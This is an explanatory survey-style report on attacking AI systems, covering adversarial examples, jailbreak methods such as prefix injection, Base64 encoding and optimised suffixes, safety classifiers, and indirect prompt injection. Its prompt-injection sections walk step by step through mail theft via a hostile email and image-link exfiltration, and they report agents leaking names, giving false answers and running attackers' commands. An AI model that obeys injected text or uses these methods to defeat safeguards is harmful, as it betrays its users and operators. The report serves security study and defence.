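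A defence can get published in this state when its designers try the known attacks, see them fail, and report success. But the maximum in the attacker's formula covers every possible change, including those that no existing algorithm would find. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used adaptive attacks to reduce a recent defence's accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

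Attackers also make mistakes. An earlier version of that evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit, and the researchers had to correct their results.

Breaking defences still took expertise in early 2025. Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 real defence implementations, and the best agent broke 21% of them. An agent that broke 75% of the simplified versions written for students broke only 13% of the real ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate what an attacker without expertise could do now.

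### What the surviving defences buy

Adversarial training has held up best. At each step of training, the developer attacks the current model and then adjusts its parameters to classify the altered examples correctly:

choose the parameters that minimise the average of [the maximum of L(f(x + d), y) over allowed d]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the start of this section, and projected gradient descent is the usual way to solve it approximately. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with a ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

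Training on altered inputs protects a model mainly against the kind of change used in training. A model that resists small shifts in every pixel may still fail when a sticker is added. Similarly, KataGo learned to handle one ring of stones but then lost to another.

Progress on the standard test is slow. "Robust accuracy" is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a fixed set of strong attacks. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues raised the best figure on CIFAR-10 from about 71% to about 74%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 survey of 186 models, lists the best as 75.28%. That model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, so the attacks make about 20 of every 100 correct answers wrong. All the models on this test date from 2024 or earlier, which may mean that progress has stalled or that fewer people now submit to the leaderboard.

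Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The best undefended model in Bunzel's survey classifies 99.5% of CIFAR-10 correctly, about six points more than the most robust one. Comparing robust models with the best undefended model exaggerates the accuracy lost to the defence, because that model may also have a better design. Robust models score 7.6 points lower on average than undefended models of the same or similar design. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the average loss is 8.5 points and the average robust accuracy is only 47%, even though the attacker may change pixels by only half as much as on CIFAR-10.

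Perfect robust accuracy isn't a sensible target, though. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that it would level off near 90% with larger models and more data. In a small study, they found that people would also score around 90%, because about a tenth of the altered images no longer look like what they're labeled as. They estimate that reaching 90% with current methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips.

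Randomized smoothing offers a proof in place of a test score. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation s and the winning answer has probability p. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the input shorter than

s × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.9 this gives 0.64, and with p = 0.99 it gives 1.16. The guarantee holds against every attack, including ones that nobody has invented.

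The guaranteed limit is also quite small. In the example with 10,000 features, shifting each by 0.02 makes a change of length 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, outside both limits. To cover that change at p = 0.99, the defender would need noise of about 0.86 per feature, 43 times the attacker's shift to each feature, and few classifiers stay accurate under that much noise. Some inputs get no guarantee. Formal verification, which proves by logic that a network's answer can't change within given limits, takes too much computation for large networks.

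Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved, and expect attacks on language models, such as jailbreaks, to be even harder to define and measure. They consider resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient for security. The fraud cases support this. A wig changes many pixels by far more than 8 out of 255, so even a face-recognition system with perfect robust accuracy might have verified the man from New Jersey.

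### Inputs that waste computation

Energy-latency attacks can use the same kind of search to find the inputs that take the most energy or time to process, which researchers call sponge examples. Language models are a natural target because generating longer outputs takes more computation.

Since 2025 researchers have tried such slowdown attacks on reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. An attacker might hide an irrelevant logic puzzle in a web page that the model will read. If the puzzle makes the model write 20,000 words of working instead of its usual 500, generating the text costs about 40 times as much. The final answer can still be correct, in which case the user notices only a delay, though the operator pays for the extra text.

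The index of Oprea and Vassilev's 2025 edition lists energy-latency attacks only for predictive AI.

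## How do jailbreaks defeat a language model's safety training?

A jailbreak gets a language model to do something it can do but has learned to refuse, whereas an evasion attack makes a classifier err. People began sharing jailbreaks for OpenAI's ChatGPT on social media soon after its release in November 2022, a few months before NIST's call opened. During the comment period, researchers published an explanation of why jailbreaks work and a way to find them automatically.

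### What safety training changes

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from the internet, and afterwards it will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers then train it on requests paired with good answers, which is called instruction tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well under those predictions. If people prefer refusals over bomb-making instructions, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests.

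Safety training doesn't delete what the model learned in pretraining. Suppose a model refuses a request for harmful instructions 2% of the time before safety training and 99% of the time afterwards. It can probably still write the instructions, because the training has only made its reply very likely to begin with a refusal. A jailbreak can therefore succeed by making that beginning unlikely again.

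*Jailbroken*, a paper that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt posted in July 2023, proposed two causes for this weakness: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. The researchers tested both ideas on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

### Competing objectives

Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and an attacker can write a request that sets these goals against each other. In prefix injection, for example, the user tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Training discourages the model from refusing a harmless instruction like this. A refusal would be very unusual text after such an opening, so the model tends to go on and answer. In refusal suppression, the user sets rules of style that forbid apologies, disclaimers and the words that refusals usually contain.

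Wei and colleagues tested whether the wording mattered, using 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. GPT-4 answered 22% of them under prefix injection, but only 6% when the prefix was a plain greeting. It answered 25% under refusal suppression, and none when the rules were reversed. The sample is small (6% of 32 is two requests), but both comparisons fit the explanation's predictions.

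More safety training of the same kind may not remove the conflict. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its pretrained version during reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues argue that this penalty builds a trade-off between safety and ordinary text prediction into the training, whatever the model's size.

### Mismatched generalisation

Safety training uses far less data than pretraining, and the data is less varied. A model may therefore understand requests in an unusual form without having learned to refuse them. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with Base64, a standard code that turns data into letters and digits. Their main Base64 attack, which also asked for encoded answers, worked on 34% of the requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude.

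GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker OpenAI model, mostly couldn't read the code, and 91% of its replies to the same attack were too confused to count as either a success or a failure. GPT-4 was vulnerable because it was more capable. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would by itself create more ways to attack them, since safety training might not cover each new skill.

The strongest attacks combined several tricks. One combination worked on 94% of 32 requests with GPT-4, and a slightly simpler one worked on 84% with Claude. An attacker who could try 28 attacks on each request would have got an answer to all 32 from both models. On 317 requests the researchers hadn't seen while designing the attacks, at least one of the best three attacks worked on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

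Patching can block a particular jailbreak. A role-play prompt popular on a jailbreak-sharing website worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude, which apparently had special training against harmful role play. But Claude also refused a harmless request made with the same prompt, and the combined attacks still worked on it.

As Wei and colleagues acknowledge, these experiments support the two causes only indirectly, because outsiders couldn't inspect how either company had trained its model. An attack can also work for reasons other than the one that inspired it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for failure are poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation,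 from tests that combined attack techniques that a model can withstand individually.

### Finding a jailbreak by search

People devised all these jailbreaks themselves, and in June 2023 it wasn't clear that an algorithm could do the same. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried two existing search methods on Vicuna, an openly available chatbot. Neither method got it to produce abusive text more than 8% of the time.

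The researchers then tested how well the attacks worked by running them on an older model, using puzzles they had already solved by brute force. The better attack solved only 11% of them, so its failure against Vicuna was poor evidence that Vicuna was safe. The researchers conjectured that a better search would succeed.

It took about a month. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the user's request as it was and searched for a string of characters to add at the end. They looked for

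the suffix s that minimises −log P(t | request + s)

where t is an opening in which the model agrees and restates the request, and P is the probability that the model gives to that opening. The search targets only the opening because the model usually continues as it began, which is also why prefix injection works. Restating the request matters because a bare "sure" could just as well introduce a joke.

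Finding a jailbreak is an evasion problem, but text is much harder to search than images. An attacker can change an image in small steps, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, whereas a language model reads tokens (words and fragments of words), which can't be changed gradually. The attacker can use the gradient to guess which replacement might help, but replacing a whole token is such a large change that the guess is often wrong.

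A 20-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10^90 possible versions, and there are 640,000 ways to change just one token. Zou and colleagues used the gradient to shortlist 256 replacements for each position. At each step they tried 512 of these swaps, chosen at random, and kept the one with the lowest loss. They repeated this 500 times.

To make a suffix work on requests it wasn't built for, they added up the losses over 25 harmful requests. A suffix made this way for Vicuna worked on 98% of 100 new requests, and one made for Meta's Llama 2 on 84%. Both searches needed the model's parameters. For commercial models they relied on transfer, optimising suffixes on two or four open models at once and then trying them on 388 new requests:

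| Commercial model | Request alone | Best short suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The PaLM 2 success rates are higher than one reply per prompt would give, because Zou and colleagues drew eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. The rates for GPT-3.5 may be high because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Searching longer for suffixes didn't always help, because after a while the suffixes began to fit the open models too closely and transferred less well.

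People were still better than automated search at writing jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues' handmade combination worked on 94% of their requests with GPT-4, twice the rate of Zou and colleagues' suffixes, although the two teams used different requests and scoring. One of Zou's colleagues also reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then worked. The suffixes mattered because they required no skill at wording requests. A developer can block one suffix, but an attacker can restart the search from a different random point and find another.

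Many success rates from 2023 measure only whether the model refused. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "illegal". Under that rule, a nonsensical reply counts as a success, and detailed instructions count as a failure if they include a warning that they are illegal. Wei and colleagues labelled replies by hand, which is better, but they didn't grade accuracy.

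### Adversarial images

Multimodal models accept pictures as well as text. A component called a vision encoder turns the picture into numbers like those that represent words, and the language model processes them along with the user's question. An attacker can therefore once again manipulate the model by adjusting pixels. Carlini and colleagues altered pictures using projected gradient descent and made every open multimodal model they tested produce abusive phrases the researchers had chosen, 100% of the time.

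Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, found that one picture could make a model comply with many kinds of harmful request. They optimised the picture to make the model MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, then paired it with 40 harmful instructions, many on unrelated subjects. With this picture instead of an ordinary one, compliance rose from 50% to 84% for requests about violence and crime, and from 49% to 91% for requests for disinformation. The starting rates show that MiniGPT-4's safety training was weak, but the attack also worked on a model built on Llama 2, which had much stronger training, raising its share of toxic replies on a standard test from 9% to 52%.

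An equivalent search for text took about 12 times as much computation and did worse. The text it found lowered compliance with the violent requests to 24%.

Limits on pixel changes are important in research on classifiers but hardly matter here, because a user attacking the model has no reason to make the picture look innocent. A guarantee against small changes is therefore of little use. Qi and colleagues had more success with a defence that adds noise to the picture and has an image generator rebuild it, which brought toxic replies back to roughly the level for an ordinary picture. However, they didn't test an adaptive attack on this defence and warned that one might succeed.

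These attacks needed access that outsiders didn't have to the leading commercial models, whose image features weren't yet generally available. The attack in *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) needed access only to the vision encoder, which developers of open models often take ready-made from a public source. Attacks transferred weakly between models in Qi and colleagues' tests, where a picture made for MiniGPT-4 raised the rate of toxic replies from the model built on Llama 2 only from 9% to 18%. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues optimised a single picture on several models together and reported success rates of up to 93% on some.

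### What a jailbreak was worth in 2023

Jailbreaks in 2023 looked alarming on nearly every measure of threat. Attackers needed only a chat window and a prompt, which they could copy from a website for free. These prompts often worked, and many people used them.

The harm was small, however. Carlini and colleagues called the harms they had demonstrated fairly benign, such as abuse "that could be found anywhere on the internet" and bad advice on how to get away with murder. Wei and colleagues' running example was a question about which tools would cut down a stop sign. A jailbreak could embarrass the company or help a spammer write messages faster. Somebody who wanted dangerous instructions was usually better off using a search engine, because a model's instructions could be made up.

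A jailbreak is useful to the extent that the model can do more than the attacker could without it. That difference has grown. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, used challenges on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category.

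Anthropic now sells two products that differ in this way. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A user who could reliably get past those safeguards would in effect have a model that Anthropic chose not to offer the public.

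### Putting classifiers around the model

As the risks grew, developers stopped relying on the model alone to refuse harmful requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added one classifier to check requests to the model and another to check its answers as they appear. They trained both on examples that a language model had written from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and forbidden. When the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

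The goal was to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most or all forbidden requests in an area, so the attacker doesn't have to start over for each one. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts on an early version, no tester found one that extracted answers to most of the target questions in the detail an unguarded model would give. The grading was much stricter than in 2023. An answer counted only if it covered enough of the topics on a prepared list, in the right context and with technical depth. The early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A refined version increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

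*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that needs less computation. A linear probe, a very small classifier that runs on the model's internal numbers while it writes, checks every exchange. It sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. This system refuses 0.05% of real queries and needs about a fortieth of the computation required to run a large classifier on everything. Testers found no universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight target questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model.

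Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that a filter less capable than the model it guards will miss requests that only the model can decode, such as those in Base64. A probe has less of this problem because it reads the internal state of the model that did the decoding. But it still has to be trained to recognize which internal states indicate an attack, and attackers will look for states that its training didn't cover.

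### How long a jailbreak takes

Because attackers can keep trying, testers have begun to measure how long an expert needs to jailbreak a model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological-misuse requests and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributed the difference to companies' investment in preventing biological misuse, and said that greater capability alone does not make models harder to jailbreak.

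Five hours would deter most casual users but not a well-funded group. If one expert spends the five hours and shares the result, many people can use it, at least until the developer notices and blocks it.

Strong protection in one area doesn't guarantee it in another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

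OpenAI has since put more effort into the model's own refusals. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison may overstate the improvement, because the tests use a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote specifically to beat earlier GPT models (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had kept out of training.

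A refusal rate of 91.5% would also be poor protection on its own, since eight independent attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success. Astra also did better than earlier models on a more demanding test in OpenAI's card, in which an attacker adapts over several turns and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in the attacker's budget. Both tests left out the classifiers that OpenAI runs in its products, so a real user should face more resistance than these results suggest. But all the Astra figures come from OpenAI, which sells the model.

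### When the attacker has the model

Classifiers protect a model only while its developer controls the computer it runs on. Meta released the parameters of Llama 2 in July 2023, and anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can run it without any outside filter. They can also train it a little more, on examples in which it complies with harmful requests, until it stops refusing. This takes some technical skill but much less computing than the original training, and one person can share the result with everyone else. The developer can't patch those copies or close the accounts of people who misuse them.

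## How does indirect prompt injection turn a document into a command?

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by putting instructions into content that the model will read on the user's behalf, whereas in a jailbreak the user attacks the model. For example, a job candidate might hide a line in a CV telling a language model to approve it, and a recruiter might then ask the model whether the CV meets the job's requirements. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

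### One sequence of tokens

The CV can act as a command because the model receives it in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's instructions and the recruiter's request. Labels mark where each part begins, and developers train models to follow text labelled as the user's and to treat text labelled as retrieved content only as information.

An operating system can stop a program from opening a file it has no permission to read, whatever the program's input. A language model has only a learned tendency to give some parts of its prompt less authority than others. Nothing enforces that tendency, and the wording of a passage can outweigh its label.

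Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found evidence inside four open models that a model can represent text as coming from the user even when it is labelled as tool output. They put different labels on the same passages of web text and trained small classifiers to identify the label from the model's internal numbers. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then labelled text that people had typed to chatbots as tool output, and the classifiers still gave it an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text. Adding a plain statement that the text came from the user had a similar effect, and injections succeeded far more often when the classifiers gave a high probability of user text. The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so larger models may distinguish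 the labels better.

### From a translation prank to Bing Chat

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted a prompt that told OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence said to ignore those directions and print a joke, which GPT-3 did both before and after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He pointed out that companies were already selling products that worked by adding customers' text to a prewritten prompt.

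Three days later a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any post mentioning remote work. Twitter users soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president if he didn't support remote work. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat many other kinds of software attack but had no reliable defense against this one.

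These attackers wrote to the model themselves. But by early 2023, companies were connecting models to search engines, and the models began to read pages their users had never seen. The first trouble was accidental. Someone who had written a critical post about Microsoft's new Bing Chat asked it to look them up. It found the post, and its replies became hostile.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *More than you've asked for*, showed how to do this on purpose and called it indirect prompt injection. They posted the paper on 23 February, thirteen days before NIST opened its call.

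The researchers ran most of their tests on a mock chat application that used a GPT-3 model and had tools for searching, opening web pages, and reading and sending mail. The tools returned content the researchers had prepared. In one test, a user asked about Albert Einstein and the application fetched a Wikipedia article containing a hidden comment. The comment took up 34 of the 1,865 tokens in the prompt, and it made the model search for a keyword that led to longer instructions. Other results were inconsistent. When the researchers planted instructions to find out the user's name, the model often failed to ask for it.

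Bing Chat was a much better target for attackers. By 1 March, a week before the call opened, Willison's *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* (2023) had linked to a demonstration on the real product. A revised paper, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), describes the demonstration. Microsoft's Edge browser could show Bing Chat in a sidebar and, with the user's permission, let it read the open page. The researchers hid instructions on a page.

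In one session, a researcher playing the user began by asking about the weather. Bing Chat answered, asked about the user's plans and work, and learned that the user was a journalist. After the user gave a name, it offered a link containing a code made from that name. The hidden instructions told it to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but did not specify how.

Bing Chat ended a conversation when a user typed in a jailbreak, but not when similar text came from a web page, perhaps because Microsoft filtered only what users typed.

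### What the 2023 tests established

Greshake and colleagues described many possible harms, and it is easy to lose track of which ones they had made happen:

| Harm | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coaxing out a user's name and passing it on through a link | Bing Chat | Worked, with a researcher as the user |
| Sending users to fraudulent or infected websites | Bing Chat | It urged the user to follow the links |
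| False or censored answers | Bing Chat | It denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and withheld *New York Times* reports |
| Stopping the service from working | Bing Chat | It often ran out of time when hidden instructions gave it long tasks |
| Email that forwards itself to everyone in the address book | Mock application | Worked |
| Taking new orders from an attacker's server | Mock application | Worked |
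| Changing the code suggested to a programmer | GitHub Copilot | Worked in small examples, much less well in larger programs |
| Stealing data from a mailbox without involving the user | Nothing | Argued for |
| Spreading false accusations about a person | Nothing | Argued for, with examples withheld |

Greshake and colleagues also avoided planting instructions on public websites, to protect other users, so they didn't show that a search engine would find and deliver an attacker's page. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins, where an assistant could do more damage. They gave no success rates, because the attack's success depends so much on what the user asks and how the conversation goes. Their results are good evidence that the attack was possible in early 2023, but weak evidence about how often it would have worked.

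### A hostile email, step by step

Theft from a mailbox, which the researchers only argued for, is the clearest case of what an attacker gains once a model has tools. Take an assistant that can read, search and send its user's mail:

1. The attacker sends the user an email. Among some ordinary text is a passage addressed to the assistant, which states that the user wants the latest contract forwarded to an outside address.
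2. The user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant's software fetches the messages and adds them to the prompt, after the developer's instructions and the user's request.
3. The model should now write a summary. But the prompt contains a passage worded like a request, and the model has learned to respond to requests. It produces a command to search the mailbox for the contract.
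4. The software runs the command. It can check that the command is valid and that the user has allowed searches, but not which part of the prompt led the model to produce it. It adds the contract to the prompt.
5. The model produces a second command, which sends the contract to the attacker.
6. The model writes the summary. If the hostile passage also contained an instruction to leave that email out, the user may see nothing unusual.

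Removing the assistant's ability to send email might not be enough to prevent data theft. If the assistant can show images in its replies, the model can write the address of an image on the attacker's server and add the stolen text to the end. When the user's device loads the image, it sends the whole address to that server. A link works too, but only if the user clicks it. Greshake and colleagues noted that even a search query can carry information out if the attacker can see it.

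In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) described three conditions that make this kind of data theft possible: the system reads content that an attacker can influence, has access to private data such as a contract, and can send information out. An assistant that summarises web pages without access to private data can still mislead its user, but it holds little for an attacker to steal. If the system has private data but cannot send information out, the attacker cannot use it to obtain that data.

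The conditions are simple to state but hard for a user to check, since a mailbox alone can meet all of them. Anyone can send mail to it, it holds private messages, and an assistant can send mail from it. People also connect tools from different suppliers to the same model. A tool that reads web pages and one that opens private files may each be reasonably safe until they are combined, and neither supplier is in a position to notice when that happens.

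An attacker who isn't trying to steal data doesn't need the model to send anything out. Bing Chat only had to read the attacker's page to give a false answer about Einstein, and an agent with permission to delete files could destroy them.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker in this example needs an email address and some idea of what the assistant can do. They never interact with the model directly, don't need an account with the company that runs it, and may not know which model the assistant uses.

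Attackers also don't need gradients or a substitute model. Greshake and colleagues reported that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, and they left their spelling mistakes in to show how little refinement the prompts needed. An injection can be an ordinary English sentence, whereas Zou and colleagues needed a long automated search to find their jailbreak suffixes.

Indirect prompt injection partly addresses a complaint by Apruzzese and colleagues that researchers study attacks too elaborate for real criminals to bother with. Greshake and colleagues cited that complaint in the first version of their paper and argued that criminals would have a reason to try an attack that was cheap and required little skill.

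Getting the text to the model is usually the harder part. An attacker can send it directly, as in the email example, or put it on a web page and try to make the page rank high in search results. Some attackers have tricked people into delivering it themselves. In one exploit Greshake's team described, a website added a hidden prompt to any text a visitor copied, and the visitor then pasted both into ChatGPT.

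### Why the comparison with SQL injection fails

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on websites that use databases. SQL is a language for giving databases commands. A vulnerable website builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, such as a username. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command to delete a table, the database treats the quotation mark as the end of the username and runs the command.

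Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the database a command with a placeholder for the username and supplying the username separately, so the database never treats it as part of the command. When Willison named prompt injection, he hoped that language models would similarly get separate inputs for instructions and data. OpenAI already had a model with two such inputs, but it still followed instructions in the one meant for data. In April 2023, Willison added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

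The comparison with SQL injection is right about the programmer's mistake, mixing trusted and untrusted text, but misleading about the fix. A database has separate procedures for running a command and storing a value, so a programmer can make sure that a value is never run as a command. A language model treats every token the same way, using it to predict the next one. David C warns that developers who expect an equivalent of the SQL fix may build systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

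David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The assistant in the example had permission to read the user's mail, but the attacker didn't. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks that with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage.

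### Instructions that wait

An injection can take effect long after the attacker plants it. Many companies connect a model to a collection of documents. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages that match it best and adds them to the prompt. An attacker who can get a document into the collection, for instance by editing a shared page or filing a support request, can write a passage that matches a common question and includes instructions. The software may then add that passage to the prompt every time someone asks the question, until somebody removes it. Greshake and colleagues raised this possibility for a ChatGPT plugin that searched personal files, but they didn't test it there.

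In a test of a model's memory, researchers gave a mock application a place to keep notes between conversations, and an injection made the model save part of the attack there. After a reset, the application behaved normally. But when the user asked it to recall the previous conversation, it read the note and began following the attacker's instructions again. *Caging the Agents* (2026) cites a later case in which an agent's memory contained a link to a document that outsiders could edit, and someone other than the agent's owner put malicious instructions in that document.

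People often call these attacks "poisoning", which makes them easy to confuse with attacks on training data. But they don't change the model's parameters, so they stop if the owner deletes the document or note, whereas a model trained on poisoned data stays damaged even after the data is deleted.

Instructions can also be hidden where a person reviewing documents wouldn't think to look. Greshake and colleagues had some success putting them inside a picture, though they tested this on a small open model because they didn't yet have access to the version of GPT-4 that accepted images. They also gave Bing Chat a prompt encoded in Base64, which Wei and colleagues used for jailbreaks. Bing Chat decoded the prompt when told to, then followed it without being told to treat the result as an instruction. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) presents a more recent attack, which alters the description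 a model uses to determine what a tool is for.

### Forged facts in place of orders

An attacker can also redirect an agent without giving it any instructions. In an example from *SPA* (2026), a user asks an agent to make a transfer, and the agent takes every step the user intended but sends the money to an account number the attacker chose. A defence that looks for suspicious instructions would find none.

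Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, developed a general method for attacks of this kind, which they posted on 6 July 2026. They divide what an agent reads into instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U. In an email, the trusted data includes the sender's address, which the mail service supplies, and the untrusted data includes the body, which anyone can write. The attacker adds some text a to the untrusted data. In simplified form, an ordinary injection aims for

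model(I, T, U + a) ≈ model(I + a, T, U)

so that the model responds as if the text were part of its instructions. Agent data injection aims for

model(I, T, U + a) ≈ model(I, T + a, U)

so that the model responds as if the mail service had vouched for the text. The agent keeps working on the user's task, but with false information.

A mail tool might give the model each email as a record, with quotation marks and brackets separating the sender from the body. An attacker can write an email whose body imitates the end of one record and the start of another, with a colleague's address in the sender field. The mail tool treats all of this as the body of one email, but the model may read it as two emails, the second from the colleague. If the user has told the model to act only on messages from that colleague, this precaution then helps the attacker by giving the model a reason to follow the fake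 email.

The same trick against a database would require exactly the right punctuation, and a programmer could stop it by labeling the visitor's punctuation as ordinary text. Language models are less strict about punctuation. When Choi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on records like these, the forgery worked 41.8% of the time even though the quotation marks were labeled this way, and 38.8% of the time with dollar signs in their place. The overall structure mattered more than the punctuation. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, complete fake records succeeded in 31% to 43% of tests, while stray fake fields succeeded in only 12% to 20%.

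They also attacked agents that people use:

- **Shopping:** Browser agents read a web page as a list of numbered items. A product review contained a fake "Read More" button with the number of the real "Buy Now" button, so an agent summarising the reviews placed an order. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gives items random labels that an attacker can't predict.
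- **Fixing a bug:** A comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, imitated a second comment by one of the project's maintainers. Coding agents told to apply the maintainer's fix ran the attacker's command.
- **Reviewing code:** The description of a proposed change contained a fake record of the agent having already fetched the code and found something harmless. The agent approved the real code, which was malicious, without reading it.

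The coding attacks worked on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. All three prompt the user for approval before running a command, but they explain the command using the forged information, so the explanation sounds sensible. Claude in Chrome requested permission to click without identifying what it was about to click on.

Attackers need to know more for this than for an ordinary injection, because they have to imitate the format in which the agent receives its data. If the tool runs on the user's computer, they can learn the format by reading the code or watching the traffic. If the format exists only on a company's servers, they may have to jailbreak the model to get it. Choi told The Hacker News that his team had done this with GPT, Claude and Gemini models, with varying effort.

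Forging a sender is an old trick, and cruder versions have worked on agents before. *Caging the Agents* cites a case where someone took over an agent by changing their display name to match its owner's. Attackers can now forge details that the surrounding software records correctly. Against an agent running GPT-5.2 with no added defences, 49.1% of these forgeries worked, compared with 0.2% of ordinary injections. But the ordinary injections came from an existing test set, so the gap may be smaller if an attacker writes new ones for a specific agent.

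According to The Hacker News, no criminal use of agent data injection had been publicly reported when the paper came out. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, but Choi said none had told his team of a fix.

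## How often does prompt injection succeed against agents in use, and what stops it?

Published success rates for indirect prompt injection range from 0% to more than 90%, depending on the agent, its task, the attacker's skill and the number of attempts. Almost all come from simulated systems. There is less evidence about agents in use, but researchers have broken into commercial products, and security companies have searched the web for injections that strangers planted.

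### A simulated office

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four workplaces for agents: an office with mail, calendars and files, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. Each workplace has a list of tasks a user might set, such as paying a bill, and a list of goals an attacker might have, such as sending as much money as possible to another account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same workplace gave 240 cases in the office, 105 in Slack, 140 in travel and 144 in the bank, or 629 in all. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in an email or on a web page.

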